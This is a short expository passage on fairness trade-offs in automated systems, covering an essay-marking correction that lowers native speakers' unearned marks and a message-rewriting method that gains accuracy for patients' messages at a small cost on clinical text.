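The objection to making one group worse off is weaker when people compete for something scarce. If a marking system gives native speakers marks they haven't earned, removing them makes native speakers worse off but lets other students win university places they deserve. The change is a correction if the new marks are more accurate. Fan and Yun's method also lowered essay scores by about 0.03 on average. An equal reduction for everyone wouldn't change a ranking, but with a pass mark of 0.60 it would fail a student whose essay had scored 0.62.

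Many choices involve a gain for one group and a smaller loss for another. In Singh and colleagues' test, rewriting raised accuracy on the patients' versions by 3.9 points and lowered it on the clinical version by 1.2. Average accuracy would rise if patients' versions made up more than about 24% of the messages. A hospital could avoid most of the loss by rewriting only patients' messages, not doctors' notes.
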